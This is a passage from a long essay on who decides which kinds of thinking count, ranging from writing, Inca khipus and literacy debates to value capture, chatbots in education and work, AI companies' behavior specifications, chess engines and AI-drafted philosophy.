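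New Learning Online's *Lévi-Strauss on the Functions of Writing* reprints a passage in which Lévi-Strauss accepts that modern science needed writing, but says that the only thing always found alongside writing is the growth of cities and empires, which sort people into castes and classes. LaFleur's *From Round to Square (and back)* (2012) quotes his conclusion that the primary function of writing is "to facilitate slavery". Lévi-Strauss saw the same purpose in Europe's compulsory schools, because once everyone could read, governments could reject ignorance of the law as an excuse.

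Derrida devoted a chapter of *Of Grammatology* (1967) to this story. He objected, as Hawkins recounts, that Lévi-Strauss's own thesis describes the Nambikwara soon drawing diagrams of their genealogy and social structure, so they had understood more about writing than its prestige. He also pointed out that they already had chiefs, quarrels and secrets, so they could not have learned domination from writing. In his view, Lévi-Strauss had repeated an old European fantasy about writing corrupting innocent people. *The kind of writing* defends Lévi-Strauss, arguing that Derrida misconstrued his theory.

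Derrida's objections weaken the anecdote more than the historical claim, because the oldest Mesopotamian tablets are mostly administrative accounts. But "always" is too strong. The Vai used their script mainly to write to people they knew, and it did not lead to an empire. Lévi-Strauss himself named the opposite exception, the Inca empire, which ruled millions of people without writing.

### Cords in court

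The Inca state kept its records on khipus, sets of knotted cords that specialists made and read. In 1912 the American historian of mathematics Leland Locke showed that many of them use place value, as Arabic numerals do. To record 336, a khipu maker tied three knots high on the cord for the hundreds, three lower down for the tens, and one long knot with six turns at the bottom for the ones. An empty stretch of cord stood for zero. Other khipus do not fit this pattern and may record names or stories, but nobody has learned to read them.

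After the Spanish invasion of 1532, colonial officials at first relied on the cords. In 1561 native lords from the Jauja valley went to the royal court in Lima to claim repayment for the goods they had supplied to the Spanish since Francisco Pizarro's arrival. Their evidence was on khipus, which the keepers read aloud while a notary wrote down the totals. In the 1570s the viceroy, Francisco de Toledo, used khipus in his inspections of the country, but told village scribes to copy the records onto paper, which he considered more certain and durable. In 1583 a Church council in Lima ordered the removal of khipus that preserved the old religion, but priests kept encouraging converts to knot cords to help them remember the sins they had to confess.

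None of these decisions required anyone to show that paper was better than khipus for counting. Spanish judges and priests could not read a khipu, so they could not check what its keeper said, whereas any literate official could check a transcript. As courts and tax collectors came to work from paper, people had less to gain from knowing how to read khipus. Herders still used simple ones in the twentieth century, and in the 1990s the anthropologist Frank Salomon found a Peruvian village, Tupicocha, whose officers wore khipus as signs of office, though by then nobody there could read them.

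### Whose literacy?

The khipu's history supports Brian Street's view that institutions shape what reading and writing are for and which kinds count. Street, the British anthropologist and critic of Goody mentioned earlier, called this the ideological model of literacy. He preferred it to what he called the autonomous model, which treats literacy as a neutral skill that has the same effects wherever it arrives. He therefore wanted researchers to ask "whose literacies" are dominant and whose are marginal.

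Street lived in an Iranian village in the 1970s. Some of the men there had learned to read in a Qur'anic school, and when the fruit trade grew, they adapted what they knew about page layout to keep accounts and label crates. The state school taught a different literacy, which led to jobs in the city. Officials tended to recognize only the state school's kind. In a conversation published by Street, Lea and Lillis, Street says the usual response to people like the fruit traders is to assume they have no literacy at all.

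Street applied the point to his own colleagues in an extract in New Learning Online's *Street on Literacy and Nationalism*, accusing the philosopher Ernest Gellner and the American educator E. D. Hirsch of presenting the literacy of their own subculture as something that any modern nation needs. Hirsch had published a long list of names, dates and phrases that literate Americans know. He defended it by arguing that poor children suffer most if schools do not teach them what richer children pick up at home. He may be right even if Street is right that the list reflects one subculture, because pupils can need to meet a standard that nobody has justified.

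Neil Postman, the critic of television, gave the tool a larger role. In his 1998 talk *Five Things We Need to Know About Technological Change*, he argued that every technology leads people to favor certain accomplishments. His example was Solomon, whose reputation for wisdom rested partly on knowing 3,000 proverbs. Postman said that people in a culture with writing consider such feats of memory a waste of time. He added that every new technology has winners and losers, and that the winners try to persuade the losers that they have won too. The Frailest Thing's *Winners, Losers, and One-Eyed Prophets* (2019) quotes a bleaker line from his book *Technopoly*, that "almost nothing that they need happens to the losers".

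Postman and Street would explain the khipu's loss of standing differently. The cords could do the same things in 1583 as in 1531, so the tool cannot account for the loss. The change was in who ran the courts. Postman's account works better where no one imposed the new standard, as in the slow decline of the memory arts after print.

### The step counter on holiday

People can also adopt a standard so completely that it no longer feels imposed. The American philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture. In *Value Capture* (2024), Nguyen describes a relative who planned a European holiday with two old friends, hoping for museums, operas and long dinners. The friends wore step counters. They refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily target. They had presumably bought the devices to be healthier, and probably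 never decided that steps mattered more than time with their friend.

In value capture, a person with rich, subtle or still developing values enters a setting that offers a simpler version of them, usually a number. Then "the simplified version takes over", Nguyen says in an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026). Nguyen thinks numbers take over because their clarity gives them an advantage, both in a person's own reasoning and in justifying choices to others. Choosing the top-ranked university is easier to defend than choosing the one where the seminars seemed livelier.

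Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops tracking people's aims, but the aims stay the same. In value capture, people come to want the measure itself, so they have no reason to complain when it goes wrong. Nguyen also objects to who designs the metrics. An abstract in Ohio State University's *Department Colloquium* points out that metrics usually serve an outside interest, such as an institution's need to manage people, so someone who adopts them takes on values "off the rack".

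Simple targets can help. Someone who forgets to exercise may be glad of a step counter, and a beginner at the piano may need a grade examination to keep practising. Nguyen's worry applies when having a number leads people to stop thinking about why they wanted it.

Institutions can make a similar substitution without anyone proposing it. In 2013 Ofqual, the regulator of examinations in England, decided that speaking and listening would no longer count toward the main grade in GCSE English, which pupils take at about sixteen. Teachers marked those tasks themselves, and Ofqual thought it could not make their marks fair and reliable. It did not argue that speaking well was worth less than writing well. But schools are judged on their grades, so a decision about reliable marking gave them less reason to spend lessons on speaking and listening.

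### The return of the pen

Chatbots have made an essay written at home weaker evidence of a student's thinking than it used to be, and supervised essays now look safer. In May 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that sales of blue books, the booklets in which American students write exams by hand, had risen by 80 percent over two academic years at the student store in Berkeley. The University of Sydney has divided its assessments into secure ones, which staff supervise in person, and open ones, in which students may use AI.

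Oral examinations are returning too, because talk is hard to fake. Ofqual once discounted them because talk is hard to mark consistently. Cost has been the main obstacle, but at New York University, Panos Ipeirotis had an AI voice agent question 36 students about their coursework for about 15 dollars in total.

Replacing term papers with timed, handwritten exams makes cheating harder, but it also rewards particular abilities. A one-hour exam favors students who write quickly and stay calm, and it disadvantages many who have dyslexia or are writing in an unfamiliar language. It also leaves little time to revise, and in Scardamalia and Bereiter's theory, skilled writers change their minds as they revise. A university that makes this change may therefore end up valuing prepared knowledge over slow argument, though it only meant to stop cheating.

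Governments are defining a new ability, AI literacy. UNESCO published a framework for students in 2024. In May 2025 the European Commission and the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published a draft with 22 competences, which include judging whether an AI's output is accurate and deciding whether to use AI for a task at all. Code.org, an American charity whose donors include large technology companies, helped prepare the draft.

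The OECD also runs PISA, which compares fifteen-year-olds around the world, and it plans to include an assessment of media and AI literacy in 2029. Pupils will work in a simulated setting with websites, social media and AI tools. PISA has no power over any school, but its rankings have influenced governments. Germany's poor results in 2001 caused a public shock, after which its states agreed on national standards and opened more all-day schools. Countries can also decline to take a PISA assessment. Only 27 countries and economies took its 2018 test of "global competence", and England and the United States did not.

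A test of AI literacy doesn't show how much the ability matters compared with, say, knowing history. Publishing the scores can still lead schools to make time for AI literacy in the timetable, leaving history teachers to defend the time their subject gets.

### What employers pay for

Employers say they want familiar skills. In the World Economic Forum's *Future of Jobs Report 2025*, a survey of more than 1,000 large companies, seven in ten called analytical thinking essential, making it the most commonly chosen skill. The wages they pay are a better guide to what they reward. The consulting firm PwC found in 2025 that jobs requiring AI skills paid 56 percent more on average than other jobs in the same occupation, up from 25 percent a year earlier. PwC sells advice on AI, and companies that ask for these skills may pay well anyway, so the skills probably explain only part of the gap.

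Some companies have made AI use an explicit standard. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, head of the online-shopping company Shopify, told staff that performance reviews would cover how they used AI, and that teams asking to hire would first have to show why AI could not do the work.

Research on payrolls suggests which kinds of thinking employers need less. In August 2025 the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed occupations. Older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The economists suggested that AI can replace codified knowledge learned from books more easily than knowledge gained from experience. Other causes, such as overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic, are hard to rule out completely, although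 the pattern remained when the economists excluded those companies.

If the suggestion is right, schools and employers reward different abilities. A supervised examination measures effects *of* a student's tools, the abilities that remain when the tools are taken away, while an employer mostly pays for effects *with* them, or what someone can do while using them. Recruiters also have to choose which to test. In 2025 Google said it would bring back at least one in-person interview, while Meta was preparing a coding interview in which applicants could use AI.

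### What two AI companies want from their chatbots

Examiners and employers judge people's thinking after it has happened, while companies that make chatbots influence it earlier, by deciding how the chatbots respond when someone asks for an answer. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is a public description of how the company's models should behave. In an earlier version (2025), the company aimed to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as was safe and feasible.

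In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a version organized around five values, one of which is human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the trade site KIberblick, lists a new principle on helping users understand and decide.

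Autonomy and agency can conflict. Suppose a student asks for a finished essay the night before it is due. Respecting the student's autonomy means writing it, but strengthening their ability may mean asking what they want to argue. Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, the model should raise what the user may have overlooked and then leave the decision with them. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a model that privately decides what people "really" want risks paternalism. So the model could tell the student about the drawbacks and, if they still wanted the essay, would presumably write it. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance in hard cases.

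Support for human agency is also a default. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that users and developers can override defaults but not the hard safety rules. A company that builds a homework app on OpenAI's models may therefore be able to have it simply give students the answers.

In *Claude's Constitution*, a longer document that Anthropic publishes and uses in training, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to avoid encouraging people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. The test is whether the person "would endorse" the reliance "on reflection". Someone who asks for computer code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to encourage independent thinking and to be wary of pushing its own views, partly because it talks to so many people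 at once.

Both companies thus leave it mainly to individual users to judge the value of a skill. This avoids paternalism, but people may struggle to judge an ability they have never had, and Anthropic's test is hardest to apply to a child. Anthropic requires users of its own app to be adults, and OpenAI has separate rules for those under 18. The documents are also evidence only of what the companies intend. OpenAI says that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Anthropic says something similar about its constitution.

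Outsiders have had some say in both documents. OpenAI takes public comments and ran a pilot study with more than 1,000 people, according to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*. Within the company, any employee can propose changes to the Spec, and staff from many departments approve the final text. Anthropic credits outside reviewers and lists several Claude models among the authors. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, counted fifteen named reviewers, two of them Catholic clergymen. In 2023, Anthropic also asked about 1,000 Americans to help draft principles, which it used to train an experimental model.

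Both companies consult people but make the final decisions themselves. Anthropic invited criticism, and Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues urged it in *Claude's AI Constitution Series* to tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law. Outsiders could then judge the company by a standard it had not written, though human rights law offers little guidance on whether a student should draft their own essay.

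### Old deciders and new ones

The table sets today's deciders beside those in the other cases.

| Case | Who decided | Means | Who was left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in Greece | Citizen audiences and rival teachers | Votes in courts and assemblies, fees | Women, enslaved people and foreign residents, who had no vote |
| Khipus in Peru | Viceroys, judges and bishops | Written transcripts, bans on some cords | Khipu keepers |
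| Printing | Guilds, censors, learned societies and book buyers | Registers, licences, journals, sales | Unlicensed printers, people who could not afford books |
| Written arithmetic | Merchants and guilds | Paid schools, rules for account books | Families who could not spare a child for school |
| Calculators | Examination boards and ministries | Rules on which papers allow them | Pupils, and traders who reckon aloud |
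| Literacy among the Vai and others | Psychologists, governments and UNESCO | Tests that resemble schoolwork, literacy programs | Adults without schooling |
| Learning and working with chatbots | Schools, employers and AI companies | Supervised exams, pay, chatbots' default behavior | Pupils, junior workers and most users |
| Writing in a shared style | AI companies and the people who rate answers | Choice of training data, ratings | Writers whose languages and customs are rare in the data |
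| Research mathematics | Hiring and prize committees, and lately AI companies | Jobs and credit for proofs | People who explain or tidy up others' proofs |

Most of those who decided were solving a practical problem, such as how to audit an account or prevent cheating, and ranked kinds of thinking as a result. Few defended their ranking, though the Leiden Declaration tried to.

### Users also choose

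The table may give institutions too much credit. People often take up a tool before anyone in authority has approved it, and Innis expected change to begin with such people. The Vai taught their script to one another without a ministry's involvement, and Italian merchants chose the new numerals because they were useful. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks and devices in January 2023 and reversed the policy four months later, when students were already using it anyway. AI companies also follow their users. OpenAI, for example, now wants its models to adapt their style to each person's preferences.

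This reply is right about which tools survive, but less convincing about which abilities people can earn a living with. The merchants could pay for the schools they wanted, but a student who would rather write every essay unaided still competes for grades and jobs with students who accept help. The student cannot change that alone, much as one villager could not restore the village's variety of ideas by giving up the chatbot. A choice can also reflect value capture. Someone who chooses a chatbot because it raises their grades may have taken from their school the idea that grades are what matters.

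Users have the most control over how a chatbot helps them. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which asks guiding questions and holds back the answer. At launch, students could switch it off at any time, and parents and teachers could not lock it on.

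## Whether generative AI differs from earlier tools

People who doubt that chatbots will harm thought often point out that critics said much the same about writing. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, recall the alarms over writing, the printing press, the telephone, the internet and the calculator. They say the predictions of mental decline proved wrong each time because people and institutions adapted, which should make us slower to believe the next one.

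The economist Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues published a mathematical model in which AI erodes a society's shared knowledge. A programmer who works out how to fix a bug and posts the answer online also helps strangers, but one who gets the fix from a chatbot posts nothing. If enough people stop posting, the public stock of answers becomes outdated, and so does the advice of chatbots that learn from it. There is some evidence that people are posting less. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, questions on Stack Overflow, the main public site for programming help, fell by about a quarter relative to similar sites. Kallel and El Louadi reply that the model predicts collapse only if people cut their own effort sharply, which nobody has measured. Some of the reasoning may also have moved to private chats.

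Earlier worries about tools are a poor guide to the worry about generative AI. The king in Plato's *Phaedrus* and the critics of calculators feared that a tool would weaken individuals' abilities. Writing and print added to the knowledge people shared, so we can't learn from their history what happens when a tool gives people less reason to contribute to it.

### Were the old alarms false?

The record on individuals is mixed too. Pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons mostly kept their arithmetic, and scholars who complained of too many books learned to use indexes. But the king's prediction about memory was never tested, so it has not been proved wrong. Some skills were certainly lost, such as those of Peru's khipu keepers.

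Even if all five alarms were false, they would be only modest evidence that the alarm about AI is false too. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that if something has failed to happen in n trials, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next is 1/(n + 2). Five false alarms therefore leave a one in seven chance that the sixth is true. The rule also assumes that the trials are alike, and people disagree about whether AI is like the earlier tools.

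Kirton (2026), in *What do we lose through using Generative AI to write?*, thinks that people who hand over writing and imagining to AI lose something more basic to who they are than the skills earlier technologies replaced. He discusses the opposing argument that we will not miss the skills AI replaces, because we do not regret losing those earlier ones. Few people today wish they could recite the psalms in any order, as Hugh of Saint Victor's pupils could. Kirton also doubts that early humans longed for bigger teeth after cooking spared them much of their chewing and let their jaws shrink. But he cannot see what having to imagine is holding us back from.

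The joke contains a serious objection. If a loss also takes away the ability to notice it, the survivors' contentment proves very little. John Stuart Mill held that the best judge of two pleasures is someone who knows both. By that standard, the best judges of a new tool are people who learned to think without it and then took it up. Adults who learned to write before ChatGPT appeared in 2022 and have since used chatbots are in that position. They may overrate a skill that took them years to learn, but people who grow up with chatbots will find the comparison harder to make.

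### Partners in thinking

Andy Clark, who with David Chalmers invented the example of Otto and his notebook, gives a different reason not to be alarmed in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argues that it is "our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems", which combine the brain with resources outside the body. Cabitza and Colombo (2026) reach a similar view in *Beyond Epistemia*, drawing on the Italian philosopher Carlo Sini. They hold that writing, tables and diagrams changed what people could compare, remember or prove, as well as conveying thoughts they already had.

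If Clark is right that people have always thought partly with tools, the fact that chatbots move some thinking outside the head is no objection to them. But a particular tool can still be a bad one to think with. The Turkish pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse than their classmates once they could no longer use it.

A chatbot also fits Clark and Chalmers's own criteria awkwardly. Otto had endorsed each entry in his notebook before he relied on it, whereas a chatbot's user may meet an idea for the first time in the answer. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2024) introduces the word "midtended" for a process between creating something by one's own intention and extending one's mind into outside things. Typing half a sentence and accepting the machine's ending might be an example, because the writer neither fully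 intended the thought nor looked it up.

### A landscape that nobody saw

Klowden and Tao (2026) make the strongest case that generative AI is different, in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*. They say that the printing press transformed how ideas spread but hardly changed what people took an idea to be, because a person still had to think of each one. Generative models can produce the artwork, proof or theory itself, which separates the product from the thought once needed to make it, in mathematics and well beyond. For example, a model can now create a pleasing landscape that no particular place inspired, using patterns from countless pictures, many of which are not landscapes.

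Generative AI can separate the polish of an argument from its correctness, which removes clues that readers rely on. Klowden and Tao say that human proofs have a "smell", an impression that experienced mathematicians form before they check the steps. People who lack the intuition to get an argument right usually make surface mistakes as well. An AI may write a flawless-looking proof that assumes all odd numbers are prime.

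Books already let people present ideas they had not worked out themselves. The king in the *Phaedrus* expected readers to talk like experts, and the scholar in Naudé's story passed off a dictionary page as two days' work. But somebody had done the thinking in those cases, even if someone else took the credit. The calculator is a closer precedent for generative AI. If you multiply two twelve-digit numbers on a computer, it will probably show a product that nobody has ever worked out. Kallel and El Louadi concede that AI may be a special case and call it the first tool to substitute for the step of inference, but calculating machines did that for arithmetic long ago.

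A calculator's designers, however, can explain every step it takes, whereas nobody specified the steps a language model takes to write an essay. Decoupling is therefore new only in work without a fixed procedure, which includes most of what people call thinking.

Whether decoupling does harm depends on what people do with the product next. Walter Quattrociocchi and colleagues gave the name "Epistemia" to the state in which plausible language replaces judgment. Cabitza and Colombo share their worry but think they make the wrong comparison, between a person backed by all of society's checks and a model on its own. Astronomers learn from a telescope even though it does not see as they do, because they know how to test what it shows. Cabitza and Colombo would ask which operation people have handed to the machine and who checks the result.

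### Breadth, manners, owners and speed

Other proposed differences, such as breadth, look weaker when we compare generative AI with earlier tools one at a time. Kirton notes that a calculator handles a limited set of problems, while AI companies advertise their products for any question, including what to have for dinner. Writing was broad too, since poets, tax collectors and lovers all used it, but they still had to compose the words. No earlier tool both covered so many kinds of mental work and did so much of that work.

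This combination matters because people relieved of one task need another to move on to. The blogger Andy Masley argues that they will find one, since there is no fixed amount of thinking to do and thinking gives people more to think about. *Outsourcing thinking*, a blog post replying to him, accepts that but objects that what people think about still matters. A researcher who hands all of a project's dull administration to a chatbot has more time for research, but may lose the feeling of ownership and the knowledge needed to make good decisions about the project.

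Chatbots differ from books more in adapting to the user than in fluency, since a book can be just as polished. Socrates complained that a text cannot answer questions or suit its words to the reader. A chatbot can do both, much as a human tutor can, but it lacks the uniformity of print. Two astronomers with the same edition could point to the same wrong figure, whereas two people who ask a chatbot the same question may get different answers. No printed list of errata could correct them all. Search engines had already begun to tailor results to their users.

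Private ownership has a long history too, and the London Stationers' Company is one example. Klowden and Tao compare AI companies to the American railroads of the nineteenth century, because both had to spend vast sums before they could sell anything. They think smaller models run by communities of users could weaken the companies' control. AI companies keep more control after the sale than printers did, since a printer could not take back a book. In July 2026, The Philosophers' Magazine published *Against AI Exceptionalism* with a note identifying its author as ChatGPT 5.4, a model due to be withdrawn two weeks later. Someone who has built their work habits around a model may have to rebuild them when the company retires it.

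Speed may matter more than any of these. Arabic numerals took centuries to spread through European manuscripts. *Closer to Language than Steam* (Fang, Tao and Li, 2025) reports that ChatGPT had more than 100 million users two months after its launch. Television and the pocket calculator also spread quickly, but they changed less from year to year. In March 2026, Klowden and Tao still thought that a fully autonomous AI could not settle a deep conjecture, but OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September.

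Speed especially weakens the argument from past alarms, because that argument relies on people having adapted to earlier tools, which took time. The Royal Society was founded about two centuries after Gutenberg's first books. Klowden and Tao offer a more hopeful example in Wikipedia. Students copied from it and many teachers banned it, but over the following years most academics came to accept it as a place to start looking for sources. Wikipedia remained recognizably the same thing throughout those years.

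### Why study the bypass?

Suppose a town is about to vote on whether to build a bypass, and a chatbot's recommendation is at least as good as any a resident could reach after a month of study. Do the residents still have a reason to study the question?

If thinking is worth doing only for its results, the residents have little reason to do it themselves. *Against AI Exceptionalism* takes this view of drudgery in writing, and points out that nobody thinks a calculation is better because someone did it by hand. Some work would still remain, because the chatbot cannot tell the residents whether they care more about quiet streets or about the fields the road would cross, and somebody has to check that the chatbot has not been slanted.

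Studying the bypass is also training, because a resident who learns to read a traffic forecast can use the skill on the next proposal. The philosophy department at Trinity College in Connecticut used this kind of argument when its staff voted unanimously to forbid students to use AI in any philosophy course, even for brainstorming or compiling a bibliography. *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use* (Weinberg, 2026) reports their reason, which is that philosophy cultivates the abilities to think, read, write and reason. *Outsourcing thinking* defends dull practice in a similar way. Its author, a former piano student, tried to learn jazz improvisation by improvising and kept producing the same few riffs. A tutor explained that good improvisers first learn many existing tunes by heart.

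But training is valuable because of what it prepares people to do. If the chatbot will judge the next proposal as well as the resident can, the resident has trained for a job that no longer needs a person, unless judging is worth doing for some other reason.

Understanding is one such reason. A resident who trusts the chatbot can know that the town should vote no without grasping why, and nobody can grasp it on their behalf. The *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* takes this view in the AI policy it published in October, writing that philosophy is done "by persons, for persons" and aims to cultivate understanding, not merely to generate truths (BJPS 2026). The value of understanding gives people a reason to follow an argument, but a weaker reason to find it themselves. If a chatbot could explain the case against the bypass in ten minutes, a month of solitary study looks like a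 slow way to reach the same understanding.

A different answer is that doing something difficult is good in itself. In *Achievement* (2015), the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process that competently causes its product, and finds much of its value in the effort. Thomas Hurka's "Games and the Good" (2006) argues that a ball being in a hole is worthless in itself, so the good in getting it there with a golf club must come largely from the difficulty. On these views, a machine's success does not make a person's less valuable, just as a cable car does not make the mountain easier for people who walk up.

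The essay by ChatGPT 5.4 objects that we don't admire a floor more because someone scrubbed it with poor tools. Hurka can reply that he most values complex tasks, in which many smaller aims have to fit together, and that scrubbing involves few such aims. The bypass is a harder case for him. Studying the plans is complex enough, but residents who cared about the town would want the vote to go well, whoever did the thinking, and would find it strange to study the plans for the sake of the challenge.

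The remaining answer concerns who governs a person's beliefs. In 1784 Immanuel Kant complained of people who let a book do their understanding for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. Everyone has to defer to experts sometimes, for example on how to design a bridge. But a resident who always follows the recommendation cannot tell when the reasons for it have stopped applying, or defend it to a neighbor who disagrees. If most residents do the same, the town still holds a vote, but its residents are no longer making the decision themselves. This reason to think for oneself does not weaken as the chatbot improves. It applies best to questions people have to settle as citizens or for their own lives, and much less to tasks like multiplying large numbers.

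### Chess and Go after the engines

Chess and Go players have already faced machines that can beat the best of them. IBM's Deep Blue beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one in 2016. Klowden and Tao note that no grandmaster has matched the top chess engines for decades, yet chess is thriving. Chess.com, the largest chess-playing site, passed 100 million registered accounts in 2022. Players train with engines, revisit old openings and look for weaknesses in the machines. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, an American amateur, beat a leading Go program in 14 games out of 15 by exploiting a flaw that another computer program had found.

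Human players seem to have improved as well. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analyzed 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, the players made better moves, as judged by a Go program, and played new moves more often. The researchers found that the improvement did not come only from copying the programs, though a comparison over time cannot rule out every other cause.

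People once considered skill at chess a good measure of intelligence. Klowden and Tao recall that people largely stopped using it to test machines once engines could win by mechanically searching through possible moves. Chess skill is still weak evidence of a person's intelligence. In a 2016 meta-analysis, Alexander Burgoyne and colleagues found that better players tend to score somewhat higher on tests of reasoning, with a correlation of about 0.24. Engines' victories cannot change what a person's skill indicates, as long as that person plays without an engine's help.

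Klowden and Tao describe a problem for people who value human thinking for whatever machines cannot yet do, which is that their list of such things shrinks with each new model. Chess players also avoid this problem, because the game is worth playing even if a phone plays it better. But a machine can put the goal out of reach for someone who aims to be the best. The Go player Lee Sedol retired in 2019 and said that even if he became the top player, there was an entity he could not defeat.

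The chess example fits Hurka's and Bradford's answer well, but it may not carry over to paid or useful thought. A checkmate has no use outside the game, so engines could not make human checkmates redundant, but the customers of a translator or an accountant want the translation or the accounts. Until the middle of the twentieth century, observatories and laboratories paid people called "computers" to work out tables by hand, and stopped when machines could do it faster. Some of those people presumably enjoyed the work, but that gave their employers no reason to keep paying them.

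Chess also has organizers who can ban engines and search players for phones, but a law firm that kept its lawyers from using AI would have to compete with firms that allowed it. Millions of people play chess, but only a small number earn a living from it, because spectators want to watch the best. If essays and proofs became like chess, many people might still enjoy producing them, and a few might still be paid.

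Buyers sometimes care who made a thing. Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* mentions a novel that lost eligibility for a French literary prize in September 2026 amid accusations that AI had written much of it. Readers and juries may want a book written by a person, just as fans want to watch a match between people.

### Who should draft the philosophy?

Academic philosophy lies between the two. Universities pay for it, but people disagree about what they are paying for, and in 2026 philosophers argued over whether AI could write it for them. Daniel Kodsi, the editor of *The Philosophers' Magazine*, defended AI-drafted prose. He argued that writers have always relied on teachers, editors, dictionaries and stock phrases, and that AI is another such support. In his view, writing exists to communicate, so whether a text is true, useful or worth reading matters more than who produced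 a given sentence.

*Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (Inframethodology, 2026), by a writing coach, responds to Kodsi's claim that in academic work "What matters is the research, not the researcher." The coach argues that good ideas would spread without formal publication, through talks, emails and working papers. In the coach's view, scholars publish mainly so that qualified colleagues can find their mistakes, and the researcher is the one whose methods then need correcting. The coach adds that composing paragraphs connects a scholar's beliefs, so that when one turns out to be false, the scholar knows which others have to change.

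This is a good reply to Kodsi's slogan, since somebody has to answer when a critic asks how the result came about, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the coach wants. A scholar who spent a week challenging an AI draft might be as ready for criticism as one who wrote every word, and writing every word doesn't guarantee readiness. The scholar's readiness to answer is what matters, and Tao's test for mathematicians, giving a clear talk to experts, would check it directly.

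The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that authorship matters to readers. As quoted in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), he grants that a sound argument is sound whoever produced it. But he says that readers have limited time, and the fact that an expert chose the words is evidence that the view deserves attention. He thinks approving a text afterwards is not enough, because people who only approve a draft let approximate words pass. Dale Miller objected in the comments that once a leading journal has accepted a paper, readers already have strong evidence that it is worth reading. Schwitzgebel's argument also depends on his claim that human experts think better than language models, so a better model could undermine it. The coach's argument would still hold, because it concerns what writing does for the scholar.

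Journals had to decide whether to publish AI-written work before philosophers agreed on whether generative AI differs from earlier tools. In August, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article written mostly by AI, which the philosopher Simon Goldstein had submitted as an experiment. According to Linacre's *Philosophically speaking* (2026), the journal knew this and published the article to provoke a debate about scholarship. Later that month, Daily Nous reported in *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that the journal would accept no more such work.

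Kyle van Oosterum would draw the line elsewhere. *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* (Weinberg, 2026) sets out his principle that writers may ask an AI for whatever they may ask of a human helper. Under this principle, they may have it check facts, raise objections and suggest cuts, but may not pass off an article it wrote as their own.

Any such rule is hard to enforce. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) reports Max Noichl's estimate that about 12 percent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI help, though the figure depends on the detection software and its settings. Eli Alshanetsky, another commenter on Schwitzgebel's argument, agreed that an expert's choice of words is valuable but doubted that journals could require authors to choose their own. Without a public way to verify who wrote a paper, he argued, editors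 would have to rely on authors' promises and on their own sense of what sounds human.
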